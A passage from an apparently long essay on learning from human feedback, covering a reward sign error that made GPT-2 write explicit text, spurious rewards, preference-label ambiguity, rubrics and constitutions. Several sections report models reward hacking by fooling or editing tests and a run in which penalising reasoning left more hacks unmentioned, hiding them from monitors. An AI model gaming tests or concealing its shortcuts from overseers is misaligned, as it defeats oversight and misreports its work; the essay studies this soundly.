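Interaction-Grounded Learning's two-option problem arises here because each pair has one winner and one loser, so an answer picked at random from a pair wins exactly half the time. This is true however good the answers are, since a pair of brilliant poems and a pair of terrible ones each contain one winner.

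A single fact from outside the comparisons can show whether pressing the button means "better" or "worse". For example, a developer who knows that sensible answers are better than random words could pair a few sensible answers with strings of random words. If raters press the button for the random words nearly every time, a press must mean "worse". As long as raters use the button in the same way throughout, a press also means "worse" for every other pair, including those where nobody knows in advance which answer is better.

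In practice developers set the sign of the feedback themselves. They record which answer won, write a loss that falls as the winner's score rises, and set the reinforcement learning stage to raise the reward. These decisions alone determine whether the learner is trained towards the preferred answers or away from them, and it is easy to get one wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the printed formula for the reward model's loss lacks its minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the experiments worked, but anyone who minimised the formula as written would train a reward model to give the raters' favourite text the lowest score.

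### A model trained to write the worst text

The same project had a real sign error. OpenAI's researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. One night the model began turning every passage, however innocent, into sexually explicit text.

The cause was a change to the code that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally an error like this would be obvious, because the training objective has two parts:

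objective = score from the reward model − β × drift from the original model

where β here sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If the sign of the whole objective is reversed, the model gains by drifting away from ordinary language and soon writes gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, apparently so that the two errors cancelled out there. The model still had to write natural English, and it now looked for the natural English with the lowest score. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so that was what it found.

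OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest a safeguard that would let any rater halt a training run, modelled on the cord Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

The raters' judgements were sound. They had clear opinions about explicit text, shared a criterion, and agreed with the researchers on what a low rating meant. More ratings, or more careful ones, would only have helped the model find worse text. A rater who noticed the problem could object only through the ratings, which the system was using in reverse. The proposed cord would give raters a second signal whose meaning doesn't depend on the ratings.

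A test with text known to be bad could also have caught the error, if it covered the reward used in the last stage of training. Checking only the reward model might not have been enough, because the sign of a correct score can still be reversed later.

Training data can reverse a reward model as well. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports training an advanced reward model on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was harmful. All the pairs came from one subject area, but the model's preferences reversed in seven others too. The language model it was built from changed less completely when trained on the same data. A pair that favours the harmful answer has the same effect on the loss as an ordinary safety comparison with its labels swapped. A developer who accidentally swapped the labels in one batch of data might therefore damage the model's preferences on subjects well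 outside that batch.

### What a learner needs before it can learn a code

These methods show that a learner can work out what a person's signals mean without being told. It can learn that one user says "dog" for correct and another whistles, and then use that code for new tasks. But it must start with some assumptions about people, and these are harder to justify for raters than for someone opening a vault.

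One assumption is that the right answer is among the possibilities the learner considers. If the user of the vault were thinking of a letter, the machine would still look for the digit that best fitted her presses. Xie and colleagues don't list the possible tasks, but their learner chooses from a fixed set of policies and decoders, and it assumes the user is either pleased or not. A rater who finds a poem clever but cold doesn't fit that assumption well.

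Another assumption is that people use their signals consistently. Occasional mistakes only slow the learner down, but a change in what a signal means can mislead it. The people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs rewarded a step when a dog was performing badly and punished the same step when a dog was performing better. They consistently praised progress. A machine that assumed their signals meant "correct move" and "incorrect move" would treat them as inconsistent, or would infer the wrong task to explain the difference. It needs the right assumption about what kind of thing people's signals are about, even if it isn't told which signal is which.

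The learner also needs an example known to be bad or good. Random words can serve as a bad poem, and random guesses as bad attempts to identify a digit. Such examples show which end of the feedback scale is good, but not what the scale measures. If a user whistles whenever a chatbot flatters her, a decoder can correctly identify the whistle as a sign of pleasure, and the policy will learn to flatter. Finding a baseline is also harder when raters disagree. If they disagree about whether a chatbot should swear, a developer who declares one answer bad has already taken a side.

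None of these assumptions is a convention in Lewis's sense, because a convention needs an alternative that would have worked as well. Yellow could just as well have been the right button, but people couldn't communicate as well if they changed the buttons' meanings at random, and most random guesses are wrong without anyone having agreed that they should be. The regress can stop because a learner can work out an arbitrary code from facts about people and tasks that aren't arbitrary, provided that someone has built those facts into it or it has learned them elsewhere, as a language model might from human text.

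## What a pretrained language model brings to feedback

The smart speaker in the previous section could learn what a whistle meant only by assuming that random responses usually displease people. A pretrained language model starts with far more information about people. Its training text contains many exchanges in which somebody writes "perfect, thanks" after getting what they wanted and "no, the other one" after a mistake, so it can connect these phrases with success and failure before anyone rates its answers. Its knowledge includes some conventions in Lewis's sense, such as using "great" to express approval, as well as facts that don't depend on convention, such as that hardly anybody wants a page of random words.

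If pretraining supplies all this, raters don't have to teach a model how to write a poem or explain a lease. They only have to show which of its existing abilities they want it to use. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this idea for training on mathematics, the "nascent hypothesis" that reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of openly published projects, brings out abilities the model already has and doesn't teach new ones.

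The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning is consistent with this, because it multiplies the odds an answer already has. If high scores for jokes multiply those odds by 20, a model that jokes in 5% of its goldfish poems will joke in 51% after training, but one that jokes in one poem in a million will reach only about one in 50,000. In practice the second model might not improve at all, because the algorithm can reward only poems that the model writes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in training make an existing trait more common.

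Feedback can reach a language model as text or as a score. When a user types "shorter, please", the model processes the request using what it has learned about English. In RLHF, an algorithm uses a score to change the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine what it writes, and the model never receives the score as input. What the model has learned about human conventions clearly helps it interpret the typed request, but the effect of that knowledge on learning from a score is less clear.

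### Reading approval in a reply

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn a task from people's replies alone. In the game it used, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes, called tangrams, in different orders. The person knows which three to five are targets and describes them in writing, and the model selects or deselects shapes. One shape might look like a bat, a lowercase w or a spaceship, so the descriptions are hard to follow. The pair wins if the model selects all the targets and nothing else within 20 turns.

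The researchers first trained a small model for text and images on 25 games between people, then had it play against workers on Mechanical Turk. After each round, a copy of the original model read the conversations and judged whether each reply expressed approval or disapproval of the player's last move. The researchers then trained the player to repeat the approved moves and ran another round. Neither copy was told which shapes were the targets.

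Over six rounds, the best version's success rate rose from 31% to 82%, and its average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of people won all of their games. The workers' descriptions also changed over time, which could have made the game easier. To check this, the researchers tested the initial model again in the final round, and it won only 33% of its games.

The method works because people express approval and disapproval in far fewer ways than they describe shapes. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can still tell from a player's groan that a move went badly. Similarly, the copy that read the replies could recognise "try again" as criticism even though the model was poor at the game. When people checked its verdicts, fewer than one in ten of the moves it had marked as approved had met with disapproval.

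The developers gave the copy a list of typical words of approval and disapproval, and instructed it to lean towards disapproval when a reply sounded neutral. They therefore wrote down part of the code, and pretraining enabled the copy to apply it to replies the instructions didn't cover.

Versions of the player that learned from both approval and disapproval did worse than those that learned from approval alone, although they also used different training algorithms. Chen, Gul and colleagues suggest that a "no" discourages one move without showing which of the many others would have been right. They also warn that training on this game probably weakened the model's other abilities, and that a malicious user could reinforce harmful answers by praising them. An ordinary user could cause a milder version of this problem by thanking a chatbot for a confident but wrong answer.

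A model can also use feedback without any change to its weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts messages about earlier attempts at a question into the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, was less accurate with false messages than with true ones, but more accurate than with none. The paper attributes this to the model often reaching the same answer regardless of the message. On hard questions, where the model's usual answer was wrong, a message meant to be false could also be right by accident. A model that discounts feedback in this way has some protection against mistaken raters, but it may also ignore a rater who is right.

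### Rewards that contain no information

A bare score gives the model no message to interpret or discount. To study what happens when the score is meaningless, Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Normally the reward goes to correct answers. The researchers replaced this with weaker rewards, rewards for wrong answers, and rewards assigned at random.

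Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, began with 49.4% of the problems right on a standard test, MATH-500. It improved under every reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

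Models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the open-source OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse when they were rewarded by coin toss or for giving wrong answers.

The researchers traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before this training, even though it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening cut the accuracy of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. The meaningless reward seems to have strengthened a habit that happened to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B and that Llama had never learned.

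Coin tosses favour every answer equally often, so it is still puzzling that they strengthen anything. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. If it is 20%, a word at 50% can rise to 60%, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but they put this explanation first in the 2026 revision.

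In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of clipping and concluded that it is too small to teach a model anything. They also found gains from random rewards in other model families, including Llama. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, and a Llama model for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced reliable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that certain layers of the network switch the model from reasoning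 to recalling memorised answers.

The gains may also be partly an artefact of a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their untrained models' accuracy too low. Shao's own team provides some support for this in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the coin tosses did.

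However, neither memorised tests nor low baselines can easily explain a more recent experiment. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen text. They trained both versions on the same answers, with the same coin-toss rewards, and tested them on synthetic problems. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. Since both learned from identical data, the difference must come from what each had learned beforehand.

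The averages matter because the best runs are misleading. In one run the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but most of the 16 runs in that group must have gained very little.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems used in training with random strings. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random strings, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical habits that some of the coin tosses happened to strengthen.

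Nobody knows yet how much each explanation contributes. These rewards also came from software, and real raters provide more information than random rewards do. But given these results, developers should be careful about what they infer from a successful training run. If a model improves after training on preference judgements, it may have learned what raters value, or the training may have strengthened a useful habit that almost any reward would have strengthened. Developers could find out by repeating the run with the winner of each comparison chosen at random.

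### The same behaviour with permission

What a model learns from a reward also depends on how the prompt describes the rewarded behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks whose automatic tests it could fool, for example by writing a program that quits before the tests run. Getting a reward this way, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. Once the model had learned to hack, it also did worse on all six of the researchers' evaluations for broader misbehaviour.

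The researchers then told the model during training that hacking was allowed. It still hacked, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. This may be because human text often describes people who cheat at one thing as dishonest in general, so rewarding the model for cheating also strengthens other dishonest traits. When the prompt permits hacking, it is more like bluffing in poker, which suggests little about how someone behaves outside the game.

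This technique is called inoculation prompting. For example, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained to write insecure code while their instructions called them malicious and evil. Without those instructions, the models rarely showed the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that they could cheat on by changing the test file. They cheated nearly every time when a sentence in the prompt pointed them to the loophole, but almost never without that sentence.

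If models understood the permission as people do, its meaning should matter more than its wording. The evidence for this is mixed. The inoculated models in the first study misbehaved again when told "You are evil", which makes sense, but some of the misbehaviour also returned when they were told "You write secure code". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites similar findings that sentences resembling the training prompt triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. It also cites work that attributes part of the benefit to having a fixed prompt during training, whatever its content. So the model may, to some extent, simply be learning to misbehave when certain text is present.

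The protection is only partial in reinforcement learning, although Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also depends on how permission is given. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on synthetic documents does not protect it from the wider effects of reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models and found that they reliably learned to hack but misbehaved on only some of the broader tests.

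A prompt could also describe the feedback itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a label describing how the training signal evaluates answers, so that the model can learn how its behaviour should change under better evaluation. The experiments were deliberately small. With preference judgements, developers might label each comparison as made by a hurried rater or an expert, then ask the trained model for answers that would satisfy the experts. The labels would give the model some of the context that a score alone leaves out.

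### A penalty for the wrong thing

Google had the opposite problem, in which training discouraged a description of bad behaviour along with the behaviour itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a plan to cheat. In one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

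*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the decline in hacking terms and thought the penalty was working.

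These figures imply that the model wrote much less about hacking but didn't hack less. If the features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop must therefore come from shorter or vaguer mentions, or from answers in which the model discussed hacking without doing it.

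The developers meant the penalty to discourage shortcuts. A model could lower it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, but only taking fewer would have meant giving up the rewards that shortcuts earned. The run was small and wasn't part of a production model, but in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this interpretation.

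Raters could cause the same problem if they saw a model's reasoning. Suppose a rater marks down an answer because the model wrote that it would guess a date. She wants it to look the date up, but the model could also avoid the lower rating by guessing without saying so. For her feedback to discourage guessing itself, she has to see whether the model looked the date up.

### Reward models with values of their own

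In all these cases, pretraining affected how the policy responded to a reward. It also affects the reward itself, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference judgements, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

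The researchers found a broader pattern using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama's reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma's did, and Gemma's ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if these rankings reflect something like values. The pretrained language models showed the same difference in the words they were likely to produce, before any training on preferences.

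To see whether preference judgements could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. When they used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

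One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversations, and a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may still give the higher score to the better of two answers about a broken boiler. The study compared the reward models with each other and not with people, so we don't know which was closer to the raters. But if two reward models learned from the same judgements and still score answers differently, those judgements can't explain the difference.

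Comparisons can leave open how much weight a reward model gives each quality, as in the earlier example of length and accuracy. Real preference data leave many such weights undetermined. For example, very few raters ever compare love with freedom. These weights must then come from the underlying language model, presumably from the associations it learned from text.

This is also why feedback can be so efficient. The tangram player learned from a few thousand games because nobody had to teach it what "bat" or "try again" means. If a rater's choice leaves something unspecified, a pretrained model can often fill the gap much as another person would. When it fills the gap differently from the rater, her judgement will appear to support a value she never expressed. More judgements help if they include comparisons that bear on that value. Otherwise, they would mostly make the developer more confident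 in a score that reflects the choice of base model.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy doesn't solve this, because that policy has the same origins as the reward model. If a developer builds both from Gemma, Gemma's associations can influence which answers the policy tends to write and which of them the reward model scores highly.

### Asking what somebody meant

A model that isn't sure what a person wants can ask. A chatbot could ask the tenant with the broken boiler whether she wants to know her rights or get help with a letter. But Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that training on preference data can make models less likely to ask such questions.

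The way raters compare answers may be one reason. A clarifying question doesn't provide any help yet, so it can look worse than a full answer, especially to a rater who thinks the request is clear. Suppose 60% of raters assume the user wants to know her rights and prefer an explanation of the law, while the other 40% prefer a clarifying question. The model then learns to explain the law to everybody, including the many users who wanted a letter.

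Raters don't always prefer an answer to a clarifying question. If they divided evenly among three readings of the request, and each preferred a question to an answer based on a different reading, the question would beat every answer by two to one. The question loses when most raters share one reading, which is also when they have the least reason to notice that other readings exist. Developers could correct for this by asking raters to judge a question by the conversation that follows it, but each judgement would take longer, and somebody would have to play the user who knows what she meant.

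## Whether written guidelines can supply a shared standard

A developer can tell raters what "better" means instead of leaving them to guess. For the tenant with the broken boiler, it might be enough to tell raters to prefer the answer that would get the boiler repaired soonest. A rubric lists separate requirements, while a constitution sets out general principles for a model's behaviour. In the constitutional method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticised and rewrote its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and an AI judge then compared pairs of answers using another.

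### How much guidelines help

Guidelines often make raters agree more. For *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark of web development, two experts rejudged 100 examples and agreed poorly with each other and with the original labels. The researchers then introduced a tree of yes-or-no tests for each request, covering what the user wanted, the page's static quality and how it behaved in use. Agreement rose, reaching 89.7% on a sample of the final data. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to a rubric made AI judges agree more with people, although the effect depended on the subject and the judge.

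Raters also follow bad guidelines. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters compared answers for 100 prompts. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time when they used rubrics written by people, and 61% of the time when they used rubrics written by Google's Gemini. This shows that the same people reach different verdicts with different rubrics. The study had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether the human-written rubrics helped or Gemini's did harm.

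Some misreadings are easy to fix. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two raters checked pictures of guide canes, which blind people use to find their way. The rubric required the cane to have "sections that are a white color". One rater took this to mean at least two white sections, but the author had meant at least one. The raters gave the same final verdict on 64% of the cane pictures, compared with 88% of the pictures of Braille notetakers. Writing "at least one white section" would settle that item, and probably nobody would object.

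### Different readers, same rules

Disagreements are harder to fix when people care about the answer. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three models from different companies and asked them whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The three experts described in an earlier section, who compared research reports, agreed about as much.

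One parent requested a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied with the spec because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, but Claude judged that the family was entitled to have its own text rewritten. Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more about ordinary requests.

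Written rules can also be hard to apply to ordinary conversations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from an earlier Anthropic constitution and asked five models whether answers in real chatbot conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgements were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%. Many of the conversations probably had nothing to do with humanity's benefit, and the rule doesn't specify how to judge an answer in that case.

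Rewording some rules let He and colleagues remove most of the disagreement about them. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When they changed it to require that answers not "promote or condone" these things, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a measure where zero means that every reader gives the same verdict. The old wording left more room for disagreement. For example, a soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the old rule, but it clearly obeys the new one.

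The new wording works by replacing a duty with a prohibition, which may not be what the rule's author wanted. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning. The experiment also used a single model as all of its readers, following 12 different instructions for reading rules, so a group of people might agree less.

Adding rules can change how a judge model applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a chatbot telling a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the same rule along with 56 others. Across six judge models, the verdict on all the rules together contradicted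 the verdicts on each rule alone in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Some of that growth could come from chance. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and the errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time. But chance can't explain why the judges' verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules differed significantly between the two settings, almost always becoming more lenient with the full list. This doesn't show which verdict was right, because a judge given a single rule may report violations too readily. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three of the models more consistent and two less consistent.

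Models trained to follow the same document can also behave differently. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five complied in only 18% of dilemmas where their answers differed widely, compared with 76% of randomly chosen dilemmas. This is partly because five different answers are more likely to include a bad one. But the share of dilemmas in which all five failed was also higher, at 5.1% compared with 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the spec contradicts itself in these dilemmas, for example where models are supposed both to assume good intentions and to withhold risky information. The shared failures could also come from a fault that all five models picked up in training.

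### What principles leave to the rater

Even if everyone read each principle the same way, a list of principles might not settle a comparison. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude this leaves to whoever judges "discretion". For example, if one answer is "take an aspirin" and the other is "see a doctor", a principle of being helpful favours the first and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second, so the rater has to decide which principle matters more. If no principle favours either answer, the rater can choose for any reason.

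To measure this, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked Americans how a chatbot should behave. They had GPT-4o decide which answer, if either, each principle favoured for pairs of answers in two safety preference datasets, one part of HH-RLHF and the other from Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. Raters also had discretion where no principle favoured either answer, so if even a modest share of the remaining pairs were like this, raters had discretion in more than a fifth of cases.

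Buyl and colleagues used conflicts between principles to infer raters' priorities. They treated each conflict as a match, won by the principle that favoured the rater's chosen answer, and ranked the principles with the formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for answers. No principle won every conflict. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect from raters who were looking for harm.

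Buyl and colleagues then counted how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order to the raters. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs. On HH-RLHF, two reward models trained on the raters' judgements reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs, while GPT-4o reversed 35% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. A small Llama model reversed 69% before RLHF and 71% after.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not pass raters' priorities on to the policy. But they measured the policy's priorities by having it choose between two answers, whereas RLHF had trained it to write answers. Its written answers could reflect the raters' priorities better than its choices do.

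When the principles all favoured the same response or were neutral, raters also went against them in 29% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14% in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had asked the raters to apply these 21 principles, and the judgements of what each principle required came from GPT-4o. A rater who went against the principles may have been careless, or may have been following a principle that wasn't on the list.

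Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that the goal itself is often undefined. They borrow "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used the term for words that can unite people because they have no fixed meaning. Few people object to "aligned" AI until someone has to write instructions for raters. The developer can then prescribe one definition or leave the definition to the raters, and this choice largely determines which of Coyne's three roles the raters can have. Kirk and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF leaned towards both approaches on a single page, where it called the evaluation of summaries subjective but also discussed disagreement as "noise".

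Better-written guidelines would help, but Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that they can't be enough. Even a perfectly clear principle leaves open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle in that case, and how much weight to give it against other principles. Somebody has to make those decisions for each case, and a label that records only the preferred response doesn't show them.

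Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was replacing its simple list of principles with a document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly describes considerations for the model to weigh, partly so that it can handle situations that rules don't cover. This approach makes it more important that the model judges new situations much as people would.

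### One set of cases, many rules

A well-known puzzle shows why that resemblance isn't guaranteed. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed it in 1982 from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

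x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. You might reply that you meant to count the two amounts together, but the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes that a model trained only on finite past uses of words can't capture their meaning. But if the argument works, it also applies to people, who learn "plus" from a finite number of sums. It therefore can't show on its own that models are less able than raters to capture meaning.

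The same preference judgements can fit several different rules, even when all of the rules are fairly simple and none is needlessly complicated like quus, which nobody really expects a chatbot to learn. Suppose raters have judged three requests for help with deceiving somebody, and a user then makes a kind of request that no rater has seen. She wants the chatbot to write letters to her mother, who has dementia, as if they came from the user's late father.

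| Request | Raters' verdict | Rule 1: refuse if the deception would hurt the person deceived | Rule 2: refuse unless somebody will soon tell her the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to steal a password | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fake reviews of a faulty heater | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A cover story for a surprise party | Help | Help | Help |
| Letters from the late husband | None yet | Help, if they would comfort her | Refuse |

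The raters' verdicts fit both rules, and so would their verdicts on a thousand more requests about passwords and parties. The developer could add a definition, such as "deception means giving somebody a false belief without her consent". Raters would then have to decide whether the mother can consent and whether something she agreed to years ago still counts as consent.

Wittgenstein discusses this kind of regress in sections 185 to 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. If following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any action could fit the rule under some interpretation. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) gives this as the reason Wittgenstein connects rules with custom, training and agreement among people. To communicate, people have to agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. If two raters accepted the same definition of "rude" but constantly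 disagreed about which remarks were rude, the definition would be of little use to them.

This agreement is nearly complete for addition. People who have been to school answer 125, and they correct anyone who answers 5. But some families would be grateful for the letters and others would be appalled, so there isn't yet a common judgement that a rule could express. A developer can still make a ruling and train raters to apply it. The raters would then agree about what the company wants, even if they still disagreed about whether the letters are wrong. That is enough if their role is to stand in for the company.

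Wittgenstein's reply also suggests that a developer should show a learner how people apply a rule in many different circumstances and correct the learner when it applies the rule differently, since people apply rules in similar ways partly because they have had similar training. A pretrained model's training text already contains many such examples. A developer could test this advice by training one model on the text of a rule and another on the same text with varied cases and corrections, then comparing them on requests of a new kind. The finding that examples in rubrics bring AI judges' verdicts closer to people's is mild evidence for the advice.

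### Matching a pattern and following a rule

Some philosophers think that a model that applied every rule to new cases as people do would still not be following any rules. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge you, ask for your reasons and hold you to the consequences. On this view, a language model's output counts as right or wrong only because people treat it that way, and they remain responsible for using it. The argument has some merit. If a chatbot gave the daughter bad advice about the letters, she could complain to the company, but it would make little sense to demand that the chatbot make amends.

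This view can't be used to predict what the model will write. Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour, however capable, could show that a model had become a rule-follower, because the test is the model's position among people. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial agents that developed their own signals. Whether they followed a rule or merely behaved in accordance with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, since the facts about their signalling are the same either way. The dispute matters for deciding who is answerable for a model's mistakes, but it doesn't help a developer predict them.

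A more optimistic view is that human feedback can help connect a model's words to the world. A thermometer's reading is about temperature partly because its makers kept the designs that tracked temperature. If raters look up facts and reward true statements about rivers, training may similarly preserve whatever in the model tracks facts about rivers, and not just whatever predicts the next word. But many raters don't look things up, and they tend to prefer confident or agreeable answers, as earlier sections described, so their feedback connects a model's words to what raters find convincing.

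Part of this view predicts how models will behave. Feedback from raters who check facts should make a model more accurate on new questions than feedback from raters who go by appearances. But greater accuracy can't show whether the model's words truly refer to rivers. The two rules about deception also lead to different behaviour, so a developer can find out which one a model has learned by asking it for the letters. Each such test can rule out some alternatives that would matter to users, though no finite number of tests will rule out every alternative.

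### Borrowing from courts and conversation

If shared standards depend on practice, developers could try to give raters and models something closer to a shared practice, like the one courts have. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a judge starts from the written rules and then looks at how earlier judges applied them. These precedents make a rule's meaning more concrete and limit how the judge can apply it. The judge then gives reasons, which help whoever decides the next case.

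An ordinary preference dataset records raters' verdicts without their reasons. Suppose raters reject the letters because the mother could never find out and object, and they record that reason. It supports the second rule in the table and would also apply to a request for fake phone calls from her husband. If they had rejected the letters because they thought the letters would distress her, the first rule would still hold, and the phone calls might be acceptable to somebody who found them comforting.

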